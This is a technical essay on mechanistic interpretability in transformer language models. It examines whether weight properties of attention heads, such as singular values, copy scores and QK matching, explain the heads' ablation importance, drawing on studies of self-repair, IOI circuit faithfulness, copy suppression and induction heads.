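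McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the opposite in most layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays, and ablated one whole attention layer at a time. In one example, ablating layer 18 made the attention heads in layer 20 contribute much more to the right answer. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, causes this behaviour. But this model was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it.

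Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the test to individual heads and ordinary text. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the remaining 0.3. They found self-repair in many later-layer heads across several model families, including GPT-2 and Pythia.

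Ablation can understate a head's direct effect when later components normally counteract the head. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP subtracts 0.7 in response. Ablating the head also removes the MLP's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Attention heads that suppress tokens earlier heads have already promoted can have the same effect.

Another part comes from layer normalisation and does not involve any later head or MLP. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so S falls to a smaller value S′, and everything that remains counts for more. As Rushing and Nanda show, if the head's direct effect changes by ΔDE and nothing else reacts, then

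Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so the 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that layer normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard the figure as rough. Zero ablation can cause especially large changes in the normalisation scale. Zero-ablating one last-layer head of Pythia-160M sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been contributing positively to it. This kind of self-repair is a side effect of the normalisation arithmetic, so a head can have a small ablation effect even if the model has no backup for it.

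Self-repair can distort a ranking because it reduces a head's effect by a proportion that varies from head to head and from token to token. For some heads in Pythia-410M, there was no clear relation between the direct effect and the change after ablation. In some cases the model did better without the head.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how serious this is. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components have far larger effects than the rest, so even a sizeable reduction in measured effect should not usually change which ones look important, except in borderline cases. McGrath and colleagues warn that the more important components may also be more robust to ablation, which would concentrate the errors at the top of the ranking. The first argument is reasonable for deciding whether a head belongs in a circuit, but it is less reassuring for a study that correlates a weight property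 with the size of the effect, because that study uses the whole ranking.

### Redundant heads

In the IOI task, separate heads can do the same job. Wang and colleagues identified name mover heads, which copy the right name to the end of the sentence, and backup name movers, which take over much of this work when the name movers are ablated. Rushing and Nanda report that on more general text, the backup heads sometimes move names even without an ablation. The backup heads apparently have the same ability as the name movers, but contribute little on the IOI prompts while the name movers are working.

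Single-head ablation underestimates the importance of both name movers and their backups. Ablating a name mover causes a limited loss because the backups compensate, and ablating a backup causes almost none because the name mover already performs the task. If two heads were perfectly interchangeable, ablating either one would have no effect, while ablating both could destroy the behaviour. The weights of both heads might suit the task equally well and still not predict how ablation ranks them.

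Ranking heads by direct effect instead of total effect does not solve the problem. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because those layers work through later ones. Ranking by direct effect would therefore overlook the first head of an induction pair. Rushing and Nanda informally observed that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to undergo self-repair. If so, the effects of ablating these heads may be easier to interpret than those of ablating name movers.

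### How the IOI circuit's score depends on the method

Researchers who report a circuit face many of the same choices as those who rank heads by ablation. They usually report the circuit's faithfulness, which for the IOI task is the percentage of the full model's logit difference that the circuit retains. Wang and colleagues obtained 87% for their 26-head circuit, using mean ablation.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating heads at every token position, including those where they should be active in the circuit, also lowered the scores. Ablating individual connections between components, instead of whole components, raised them. The combination of these choices that best fits Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit had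 a median score well above 100%, so the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Some other combinations gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit favoured the wrong name.

The score even depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 100%, but averaging the percentages for each prompt gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues found substantially higher scores with the second. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so an average near 100% may combine prompts where the circuit's logit difference is far above the model's with others where it is far below.

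Miller and colleagues used Tracr, a tool that compiles a known program into the weights of a tiny transformer, to test whether the choice of ablation method can change the circuit itself. One such model calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". Its attention head needs the input's position information, which is the same for every text of a given length. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit has to include the connection from the input to the head. Resample ablation replaces the information with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out.

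An earlier benchmark used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, which penalized three automatic search methods that relied on resample ablation or an approximation to it. When Miller and colleagues used the resample-ablation circuit as the standard instead, all three methods recovered it perfectly. They compare this to the IOI task, where zero ablation suits a researcher who wants to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation suits one who wants only the mechanism that chooses between the names.

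### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even with a fixed method, the analysis may not single out one circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or (whether exactly one of two inputs is true). The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits reproduced its answers perfectly. On average, each of these had more than 500 valid interpretations of which logical operations its neurons perform.

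The 85 circuits can overlap, so they are not 85 independent mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues also stress that such networks differ drastically from language models, and one of their results suggests that the problem could be milder in language models. Training a network on more logical operations at once reduced the number of valid explanations, at least up to four operations. However, larger networks had more valid explanations, and a language model is both larger and trained on many more tasks.

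The evidence from language models is less complete but supports the same conclusion. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that a task can have several faithful circuits with few connections in common. A large model has so many possible subsets of connections that some very different ones add up to nearly the same output. If the right answer scores well above the alternatives, these small differences do not change the model's prediction. The proof assumes that the model is approximately linear near the inputs in question. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a more concrete case in Llama-2 7B, where several pathways write the answer in parallel during step-by-step reasoning.

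A weight property shared by the heads of one circuit may therefore be missing from another circuit that performs just as well. Comparisons between the circuits of two models can also depend on how ties between heads are broken. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers with 128 heads per layer to choose the next step in simple logical proofs. They compared the ten highest-scoring heads of an ordinary model with those of a version in which 75% of the weights were zero. The two lists overlapped heavily, but many heads had equal scores, and a fixed rule for breaking ties tends to pick the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply.

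## What must hold for a weight property to explain a head's importance?

Even a perfectly reliable ranking would not explain why the top heads matter. Suppose a head ranks near the top under ablation, and its OV matrix has one unusually large singular value. That value may not be why the head matters, since it might serve some other function of the head, or every head in the same layer might have a similar one.

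### Three separate questions

Researchers may want to know why ablating a head harms the behaviour, what the head computes, or why their procedure picked that head. These questions can have different answers. For example, a head might add the same vector to the residual stream on every prompt. Ablating it would harm the model if later layers relied on that vector, even though the head computes nothing about the prompt.

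*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) describes a less extreme case in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where head L23H12 (layer 23, head 12) seems to support the right answer without being specific to arithmetic. Ablating the head lowers the probability of the right answer to arithmetic problems, but the model needs it mainly at the positions where it gives the answer. In a larger test, the model lost about 9% of its arithmetic answers after ablation and up to 10% of its answers on another type of task, mostly questions about clock times.

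A procedure may pick a head for reasons that have little to do with what the head computes or how much damage ablating it does. Quirke ranked heads by selectivity, which is the damage to one type of task minus the largest damage to any other type. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, L15H3 ranked first for arithmetic, although ablating it lowered the log-probability of the right answer by only 0.039. Ablating L0H29, which ranked third, lowered it by 0.877 but did almost as much damage to another type of task. Ranking by damage alone would have put L0H29 above L15H3. The order of the two heads therefore depends on which score the researcher chose, and no property of their weights can explain that choice.

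Layer position can matter in the same way, as it may have done for the three layer-0 heads in Huang's top five.

Mechanistic Validity's *B01 — SVD / Spectral Analysis* does not separate these questions when it suggests checking whether the heads found by patching have "structurally distinctive spectra that explain why they were selected". Patching selects heads by their effect on the metric, so a head's spectrum could explain its selection only by explaining that effect.

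### How the weights enter the ablation effect

A first-order approximation shows how the weights contribute to that effect. Write m for the metric, such as the logit difference, and h_i for the head's output at position i. Let g_i be the gradient of m with respect to h_i, which gives the change in m for a small change in each entry of h_i. Zero ablation changes the output by −h_i, so m falls by approximately g_iᵀh_i. Substituting the head equation gives

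m(h_i) − m(0) ≈ g_iᵀ Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j.

For ablation at every position, we sum these terms over i. For mean ablation, we replace h_i with h_i minus its average.

Only W_OV in this formula is a fixed property of the head. The attention A_ij depends on the QK matrix and on the text, the input x_j comes from earlier layers, and the gradient g_i depends on the later layers and the metric. The singular value decomposition of W_OV separates these influences further:

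g_iᵀh_i = Σ_j A_ij Σ_k σ_k (g_iᵀu_k)(v_kᵀx_j).

Each direction's contribution is the product of its singular value σ_k, the attention, the alignment of its output direction with the gradient, and the alignment of its input direction with the actual input.

Suppose two heads each have a rank-one OV matrix, and only one attended position matters. For both heads, the output alignment is 0.5 and the input alignment is 1. One head has a singular value of 10 but puts only 0.02 of its attention on the position, so its effect is 10 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.1. The other has a singular value of 2 but puts 0.9 of its attention there, so its effect is 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.9, nine times as large despite the smaller singular value.

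Singular values do not even determine whether a head helps or harms. Reversing the sign of every entry in W_OV leaves all of its singular values unchanged, along with its norm, top ratio and effective rank. The head attends to the same positions as before, but its output now points the opposite way. If the gradient stays the same, an effect of 0.9 becomes −0.9. (The copying score also changes sign, because it uses eigenvalues.)

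Because the attention proportions sum to one, the first-order effect at a position cannot exceed the largest singular value, σ₁, times the length of the gradient g_i times the length of the longest input. In GPT-2 small, layer normalisation gives every input nearly the same length, about 27.7, once the gains are folded into the weights. A very small σ₁ therefore rules out a large effect unless the gradient is large, but a large σ₁ does not guarantee one.

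The QK matrix is harder to connect to the effect because it acts only through the attention. Doubling an OV matrix doubles the head's output, but doubling a QK matrix changes how the head divides its attention between positions. For example, it turns attention scores of 2, 0 and 0 into 4, 0 and 0, which raises the attention to the first position from 0.79 to 0.96 and lowers the attention to each of the others from 0.11 to 0.02. The head's contribution then grows by about a fifth if the useful information is at the first position, whereas it shrinks to about a sixth of its size if the information is at one of the others.

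### Where the approximation fails

A gradient describes the effect of small changes, but ablating a head can be a large change. Suppose only two names are plausible answers, and the right one leads by 6 logits. The head contributes 8 to this lead, and everything else contributes −2. Ablating the head puts the right name 2 logits behind, and its log-probability falls by 2.12. The first-order estimate of this fall is only 0.02, because the model gave the right name a probability of 99.8% before ablation, and a small change to the lead would hardly have affected its log-probability. With the logit difference as the metric, the estimate would have been correct in this example.

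The approximation can also be too high. The gradient includes the response of later components to a small change, but some components respond only to a large one. If a backup name mover changes its attention only after a main name mover's output has almost disappeared, the gradient at full output will not reflect the compensation.

We can correct both errors by averaging the gradient as the head's output is scaled from zero to its normal level. With this average in place of g_i, the formula is exact for any smooth metric. The averaged gradient depends on the head's output, so the factors are harder to separate, but the attention, the inputs and the later layers still matter as much as the weights do. The example of the two rank-one heads does not depend on the approximation, because the formula is exact even without averaging when the metric responds linearly.

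### Four conditions for an explanation

For a weight property to explain a head's importance, four conditions should hold:

- The property differs between the selected heads and comparable heads.
- It follows from the role that the researcher claims for the head.
- The head uses it on the task's inputs.
- Changing the property changes the head's effect.

A head should at least be compared with other heads from its own layer. Three of the name movers in the IOI circuit are in layers 9 and 10 of GPT-2 small, where OV norms tend to be large whatever a head does. Mechanistic Validity proposes comparing the mean effective rank of heads inside a circuit with that of heads outside it, but does not mention matching them by layer. Layer matching, however, leaves few heads to compare. If a head has the highest value of the 12 in its layer, that is weak evidence, because any given head has a one in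 twelve chance of ranking first.

A property follows from a claimed role if the head could not perform the role without it. A name mover's role is to copy names, so its OV matrix should turn a name into a higher logit for the same name. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the IOI circuit points out that an OV matrix that did not preferentially copy names would refute the label. A large Frobenius norm has no such connection to copying. It shows that the head is strong, but does not explain why the head would favour the right name.

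The role also has to describe the head's internal operation accurately. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* requires each step of a proposed algorithm to match the corresponding step in the network as closely as possible, and the algorithm's outputs to be similar to the network's. For example, "copies the name that does not repeat" would describe the output of the whole IOI circuit fairly well, but it would be the wrong role for a name mover, because a name mover depends on earlier heads to steer its attention away from the repeated name.

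Some heads may not have a separate role. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* studied transformers trained on sequences generated by several independent hidden factors. The task constrained only the sum of the heads' contributions. Some heads specialised in one factor, others combined to handle one, and others contributed to several. For example, if a prediction requires a total contribution of 2, one head may add 2, two heads may add 1 each, or one may add 3 while another subtracts 1. The model's behaviour is the same in all three cases, but ablating a single head has a different effect in each. Part of a head's importance may therefore reflect how training happened to divide the contributions among heads.

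The head must also use the property on the task's inputs. *An induction head in disguise*, a post by a newcomer to interpretability, gives a small example from a character-level transformer trained on Nietzsche. One head had the OV half of a bracket-completion mechanism, but its QK matrix did not direct its attention to the right place. Anyone who looked only at the OV matrix would have credited the head with an ability it could not use.

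Researchers can test whether a direction is used by recording the actual inputs and gradients and calculating each direction's term in the formula. Suppose one direction has a singular value of 10 and an input alignment of 0.01, and another has a singular value of 1 and an input alignment of 1. If the attention and output alignment are the same for both, the second contributes ten times as much. A head can behave quite differently on broad data than on a specific dataset, as the Transformer Circuits Thread notes, so its strongest directions may serve functions that the task doesn't require.

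These comparisons still do not show that the property causes the head's effect, because ablation removes all of a head's directions at once, including any unrelated to the property. A sharper test would edit only the property. For example, a researcher could remove one direction from the OV matrix and compare the damage with that from removing another direction of similar strength. If the damage is the same, the head's effect does not depend specifically on the first direction.

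A successful edit is not conclusive either, because changing the weights could make a new pathway available. Quirke cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which patching part of a model's internal state changed its output through a dormant pathway that the model did not use on the original input. This objection applies less to an edit that weakens an existing effect than to one that produces a new effect, though the weakening edit may still cause general damage.

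### Do distinctive spectra corroborate a circuit?

Mechanistic Validity, a project that organises existing methods (taxonomy last updated in May 2026), proposes a way to connect weights with causal evidence. According to its page on spectral analysis, if certain heads carry a behaviour, their weights should look different from those of other heads. They might have a few dominant singular values, interpretable singular vectors, or a clear gap between strong and weak directions. Such a difference would corroborate the causal finding. If every head has a flat spectrum, the weights don't support the claim.

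The argument depends on the two kinds of evidence being independent. Mechanistic Validity's *Layers Overview* classes ablation as causal evidence and weight analysis as structural evidence. It counts agreement between the two as stronger than agreement between two causal methods, because causal and structural methods fail in different ways. This is reasonable, since a misplaced hook, for example, can ruin an ablation but cannot affect a singular value decomposition of the weights.

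The project also cautions that singular values show what a circuit could compute, but only causal tests can show that the model needs a head. It notes that a head with low effective rank may be irrelevant and one with high effective rank may be critical, so its proposal is a claim about tendencies. Mechanistic Validity's *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* adds that claims based only on weights miss dynamic behaviour.

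A head that performs a single operation does not need a concentrated spectrum, contrary to the project's prediction that such a head will have one or two dominant singular values. Take copying the previous token. A rank-one OV matrix always writes along the same line, so it promotes one token the most when the input's component along v₁ is positive and another when it is negative. It can therefore favour at most two tokens, however many different tokens it receives. Copying many different tokens reliably takes many directions, preferably of similar strength.

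A spectrum close to random also fails as a test of a head's importance. A flat spectrum can still contain directions that align with the task's inputs and the gradient, as the formula requires. Most QK matrices in GPT-2 small have spectra close to those of random products, so a circuit made of such heads would lack spectral support however strong the causal evidence for it was.

The project's IOI case study reports that three name movers have high singular values along the directions of name tokens. This is better evidence than a distinctive spectrum because it is about what the directions represent, and heads with the claimed role should have this property. The study calls the whole circuit "causally suggestive", partly because nobody has tested whether it is specific to the IOI task.

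The case study's evidence for agreement between weights and patching is weaker. It uses the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. Mechanistic Validity's *D — How to Choose an Instrument* counts an index of at least 0.5 as strong agreement. Two lists of 26 heads would need to share at least 18 to reach that threshold, whereas two random lists from the 144 heads would share about 5 on average. The case study estimates an index of about 0.61 but says that nobody has reported a systematic comparison, so the estimate is weak evidence.

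The site has several other errors. Its reference for Millidge and Black's work on singular values gives the preprint number of a paper about trends in computing power, and its reference for a paper on superposition gives that of a paper about training instability. It credits effective rank to "Roy & Bhatt" instead of Roy and Vetterli. Faithfulness measures how much of the model's performance the circuit retains on its own, but the case study treats the circuit's 87% faithfulness as an 87% drop in performance when the circuit is ablated. The drop could be much smaller if the other heads can partly perform the same function.

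One of these errors could affect a spectral analysis. The site gives the QK product as a 64 by 64 matrix in GPT-2 small, matching the head's inner size, but the matrix that compares two residual stream vectors is 768 by 768. The singular values of the smaller product, W_Q W_Kᵀ, depend on how training divided the weights between W_Q and W_K, so they do not describe what the head computes.

### A cause or a marker?

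A weight property could correlate with a head's ablation effect even if the property plays no part in the behaviour, because training shapes both. The property would then be only a marker of importance. For example, a head that has come to serve many purposes during training might have both an unusual spectrum and a large ablation effect on almost any task.

The first-order formula shows how the link could arise. The gradient of the metric with respect to the OV matrix is

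∂m/∂W_OV = Σ_i Σ_j A_ij g_i x_jᵀ.

If we multiply each entry of this gradient by the matching entry of W_OV and add up the products, we get exactly the first-order effect of zero-ablating the head at every position. A small step along the gradient therefore tends to increase the head's effect on m, and it also changes the singular values. Training is less direct, since it updates W_O and W_V separately and combines gradients from many texts, but this link between the gradient and ablation is still a reason to expect some correlation between learned structure and importance.

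*Small Singular Values Matter* provides related evidence from whole weight matrices. Where the largest and smallest singular values depart from random-matrix predictions, their singular vectors overlap considerably with the main directions of the model's activations. The learned structure therefore reflects the data that the matrices process, but this does not show that it serves any particular behaviour. A measure based only on the largest singular values would also miss how training changed the smallest.

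A weight property can help explain a head's importance even if training produced both. Training also produced the directions a name mover uses to copy names, and those directions can carry the head's effect. The objection that both come from training is strongest against summary measures such as effective rank, which do not specify what the structure is for. It is much weaker when a researcher has shown that a particular direction receives a name on the IOI prompts and raises that name's logit.

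Comparing tasks can help separate the two readings. If the property explains importance for copying, it should predict ablation effects better on copying than on unrelated tasks. Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Theory* takes this principle from the psychologists Campbell and Fiske, who argued in 1959 that measures of the same thing should agree and measures of different things should disagree. If weight analysis and patching pick out the same heads for every task, both may be detecting heads that are generally active. Even then, the weight property could help researchers decide which heads to test first.

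Lin and Liu (2026) make a broader version of the objection in *Position*. A result can be consistent with a proposed mechanism without showing that the mechanism is the cause, so they ask researchers to state the assumptions that would justify the causal claim. For activation patching, these include that the patch does not activate a dormant parallel circuit and that the metric reflects the property of interest. Eight of the ten interpretability papers they audited relied wholly or partly on a measure such as faithfulness without separating it from those assumptions.

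Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and a single person coded them, so the audit does not show how common the problem is. A second audit used 30 papers and two coders, but the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, so it cannot show that the main texts leave out the assumptions. The logical point doesn't depend on either audit.

### A stress test of head roles

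A weight property can follow from a head's role only if the head has that role. Quirke tested whether the usual evidence is enough to establish one. The study used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, with 25 prompts for each of five types of task: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Zero ablation selected five heads for each combination of model and task, and Quirke then asked up to three further questions about the selected heads:

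- Can a simple classifier read the type of task from the heads' outputs?
- After ablation, does restoring a head's normal output on the same prompt repair the damage?
- Does moving a head's output into another prompt also move the operation, for example from addition to subtraction?

The clock-time heads in Qwen show how the answers can differ. Ablating all five lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on clock-time tasks and by at most 0.486 on any other type of task. For L0H0, the most selective head, restoring its normal output at the prompt's positions repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it, while restoring it at the answer's positions repaired only 6%. These results might suggest that L0H0 signals which operation the model should perform.

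Quirke then copied the output of L0H0 from an addition prompt ("What time is it three hours after…") into a matching subtraction prompt. The answer to the addition prompt became 3.4 times as probable. But in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, the corresponding answer became 3.8 times as probable. Unrelated wrong answers also became more probable. The head's output carried general information about the prompt and nothing specific to addition. This is less surprising for a head in layer 0, which receives no output from earlier layers.

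None of the heads or sets of heads that Quirke highlights passed the transfer test. In eight of these cases, restoring the output at the prompt's positions repaired most of the damage, but moving it to another prompt had almost no effect, had the wrong effect, or did no more than the controls. The eight cases are not fully independent, because two are sets of five heads that include another head on the list. The full set of controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task.

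Readable structure was not enough to explain a head's importance either. Quirke applied singular value decomposition to the outputs of Qwen's L14H15 and found directions that carried information about order across numbers, letters, dates and times. Adding this signal at a later layer raised the log-probability of the answer it favoured by 0.222. In a harder test on ten prompts where the model was nearly undecided, it changed none of the answers, and controls with the same answer moved about as much. These directions came from the head's activations, not its weights, and Quirke did not test any weight signature. Still, a weight direction that matches a task's tokens could also be easy to read but have little influence.

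The failed transfers do not prove that the heads lack a specific role, because the method may have been unable to detect some real roles. To check the method, Quirke tested a vector known to encode a task. Adding it raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80% on prompts that left the task unclear, but never worked when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. The head transfers also had to overcome explicit instructions. In a small transformer trained on addition and subtraction, a similar intervention did override the instruction, but only one of three training runs had formed a suitable internal signal.

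Transfer is also the wrong requirement for some roles. A name mover's output contains the name the head copied, so moving that output to another prompt should transfer the name, not the operation of finding the right one. Quirke's test applies to the claim that a head carries a reusable instruction such as "add". A fairer test for a copying head would change the name at the position the head attends to and check whether the head's output changes to match.

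## Which heads have weights that account for their role?

For a few heads, researchers have worked out what the weights should do if the head has a particular role, then found that the weights do it. Several of the best-studied examples are in GPT-2 small. Researchers have not shown that the weights explain the whole effect of any of these heads, but for some heads the weights explain a definite part of it.

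### Name movers

Wang and colleagues found the name movers in the IOI circuit without examining the heads' weights. They used path patching, a version of activation patching that changes a head's output along only some routes through the model. They replaced each head's output on an IOI sentence with its output on a copy of the sentence that had three unrelated names. They did this only on routes to the logits that bypass all other attention heads, so they measured the head's direct effect. Patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 lowered the logit difference sharply, while patching L10H7 or L11H10 raised it.

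On average, the first three heads put 0.59 of their attention on the right name. The more attention a head paid to a name, the more strongly it wrote in the direction that raises that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads copy any name they attend to, and they tested this on the OV matrices in four steps:

1. Take the residual stream vector at the position of a name, just after the first MLP.
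2. Multiply it by the head's OV matrix. The result is what the head would write if it paid all of its attention to that name.
3. Apply the final layer normalisation and the unembedding, to get a logit for every token.
4. Check whether the name is among the five tokens with the highest logits.

A head's copy score is the percentage of 1,000 samples that pass this check. All three name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for the average head. The negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, lower the logits of the names they attend to, so Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of these heads' OV matrices before running the check. The negative name movers then scored 98%, compared with 12% for the average head.

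A random token would be in the top five of about 50,000 only once in 10,000 tries, so these scores are strong evidence that the heads' OV matrices copy names. They are weaker evidence that copying distinguishes name movers from other heads, because the comparison is with the average head, not with heads from the same layers. If that average covers all 144 heads, a value just below 20% is compatible with as many as 30 heads scoring 95%. In the reversed test, the average would still be nearly 11% without the two negative name movers, which implies that some other heads suppress names too.

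Copying does not set the name movers apart from their backups either. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then picked out as backups the eight heads with the largest direct effects after this ablation and looked at what those heads do in the intact model. Four closely resembled name movers. Two attended equally to both names and copied both, one copied the repeated name from its first mention, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. All eight copy names, so what separates them from the name movers is mostly where they attend and how strongly they write. The copy score measures neither. (Doubling the OV matrix would leave the order of the logits unchanged.)

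The OV matrix also can't explain why a name mover copies the right name, since it would copy the wrong one just as well. Wang and colleagues traced the choice to four earlier heads, L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10, which affect the name movers' queries. When this connection was patched, the name movers attended more to the repeated name and less to the right one. The copy score therefore explains why the attended name's logit rises, but the choice of name depends on the head's input. The copy score also doesn't show that the copying directions account for the effect of ablating the head. Later edits to individual singular directions in the IOI circuit are meant to test this.

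Wang and colleagues did not have time to run similar checks on some other heads in the circuit, including the ones that detect the repeated name.

### L10H7 and copy suppression

On the IOI task, L10H7 seems to make the model worse, because it lowers the logit of the correct name. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied what the head does on ordinary text, using OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's training data.

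McDougall and colleagues proposed that the main role of L10H7 is to suppress naive copying. Given "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" again because it has already appeared. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more probable. The researchers first looked for this behaviour in the 5% of cases where the head helped the model most, which account for half of the head's benefit. In a sample of these cases, 80% were copy suppression, meaning that the model was predicting a word from the text, and the head attended to that word and lowered its logit.

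The test of the OV matrix uses the expanded matrix

W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E),

where MLP₀(W_E) is the output of the first MLP for each token. Each column of this matrix lists how attending to one token changes the logit of every token in the vocabulary. If the head suppresses what it attends to, the diagonal entry should be among the most negative in the column. For 84.70% of tokens it was among the ten most negative, and for 98.86% it was in the lowest 5%. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".

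The first MLP appears in the formula because later layers of GPT-2 small seem to identify tokens more by that MLP's output than by the original embedding. McDougall and colleagues tested this by deleting the embedding from the residual stream after the first MLP. The model's average loss, which measures how poorly it predicts the next token, fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. This result also supports Wang and colleagues' choice of starting point for the copy score.

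McDougall and colleagues then checked whether the OV result holds on real text. They collected pairs of positions in OpenWebText where more than 10% of L10H7's attention from one position went to the other. In 78.24% of these pairs, the attended token was among the ten tokens the head suppressed most. This is close to the figure from the weights, so the head does use the property on its normal inputs. In 42% of the pairs, the attended token was in the top ten but the head suppressed another token more, usually a close variant such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". L10H7 therefore seems to suppress close variants of a word as well as the exact token.

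The QK matrix should make the head attend to whatever token the model is predicting. To test this, McDougall and colleagues used a token's unembedding vector as the query, to represent a prediction of that token, and the first MLP's output for each token as the keys. For 95.72% of tokens, the token's own key got the highest attention score.

This result could be trivial, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so a head that only matches identical tokens might produce it too. As a control, McDougall and colleagues replaced the query with the first MLP's output, which represents a token in the text rather than a predicted one. The match became much weaker. L3H0, a head that detects repeated tokens, showed the opposite pattern, as expected. For the name movers, the matching key had a median rank of 561 at best, so their QK matrices don't match tokens with either query.

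The most convincing comparison comes from GPT-2 Medium, where McDougall and colleagues ran the QK test on every head. The two heads that stood out most were among the three with the most negative effects on the IOI task. The researchers found them by searching the weights for the property, rather than by examining the weights of heads chosen for their effect, and both heads were already known for their effect on behaviour.

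### How much of L10H7 does copy suppression explain?

McDougall and colleagues attribute 76.9% of L10H7's impact to copy suppression. To calculate this, they removed everything from the head except copy suppression and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the head equation, the output at each position is a sum of vectors, one from each attended token. They restricted this sum in two ways:

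- From each attended token's vector, they kept only the component that lowers the token's own logit.
- They kept the vectors only from the 5% of preceding tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that position, and replaced the others with their averages.

They measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when the two are identical. The share explained is

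1 − D_restricted / D_ablated,

where D_restricted is the average divergence from the original predictions when the head can only suppress copying, and D_ablated is the average divergence when mean ablation removes the head's direct effect. For example, if ablation caused a divergence of 0.1 and the restriction caused one of 0.0231, the share explained would be 1 − 0.231 = 76.9%. In the 1% of cases where ablation changed the predictions most, the share was 88.1%.

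When McDougall and colleagues applied the same restrictions to the other heads in layers 9 to 11, many of them also scored above 50%. L10H7 had the highest score, at 76.9%, but its lead over those heads is much smaller than one would expect from that score alone.

Copy suppression explains 82% of L10H7's effect when measured by the average change in loss, but only 45% when measured by the average size of the change, regardless of its direction. L10H7 harms the prediction almost as often as it helps, and these cases partly cancel in the first measure but not in the second.

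The calculation also reveals less about the QK matrix than about the OV matrix. Restricting only the output left 81.1% of the effect, and restricting only the source tokens left 95.2%. But the second restriction is mild, because the head still divides its attention among the remaining tokens as before. In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention to each token using only the part of the query that lies along the token's unembedding vector. This preserved just 25% of the head's effect, which rose to 61% when they also included related words and fitted two extra parameters for every token in the vocabulary. Another part of the query therefore affects where the head attends, but they could not identify what it represents.

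The weights of L10H7 therefore explain what it writes better than where it attends. Still, the explanation applies to more than one task. On IOI prompts, when the name movers predict the right name, L10H7 attends to that name and lowers its logit. On repeated random tokens, it suppresses the token that an induction head would promote, more than any other head in GPT-2 small does. A researcher who had seen only the IOI result might have looked for something specific to names in the weights.

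### Induction heads

Olsson and colleagues compared both halves of the induction mechanism, matching in the QK matrix and copying in the OV matrix, with behaviour in small models without MLPs.

The copying test gives the model 25 random tokens and calculates how much each head's output raises the logits of the tokens in the sequence. A head scores high if most of the increase goes to the token it is attending to. This behavioural score reportedly correlates well with the eigenvalue-based copying score, which is calculated from the OV matrix alone.

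They measured the QK half on a sequence of 25 random tokens repeated four times, by averaging the attention that each head paid to the token that induction would predict. The corresponding weight measure has to include an earlier head, because the match depends on information that a previous-token head has moved. For each later head, Olsson and colleagues calculated

W = Σ_k a_k W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV⁽ᵏ⁾ W_E,

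where W_OV⁽ᵏ⁾ is the OV matrix of earlier head k, and a_k is the average attention that head k pays to the previous token on a sample text. An entry of W shows how strongly a current token attracts attention to a position whose previous token is some given token. The diagonal entries are the ones where these two tokens are the same, so their sum should be large for an induction head. This sum also correlated well with the measured attention. (It isn't a pure weight measure, because one has to run the model to find a_k.)

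These comparisons do not depend on an earlier selection of important heads, but they link the weights to copying and matching, not to the damage from ablation. Olsson and colleagues showed separately that ablating induction heads in small models greatly reduces in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it sees more of a text. Together, the two results make a good case that the weights explain the importance of these heads in small models. The case does not extend to larger models because Olsson and colleagues did not run the ablations on them.

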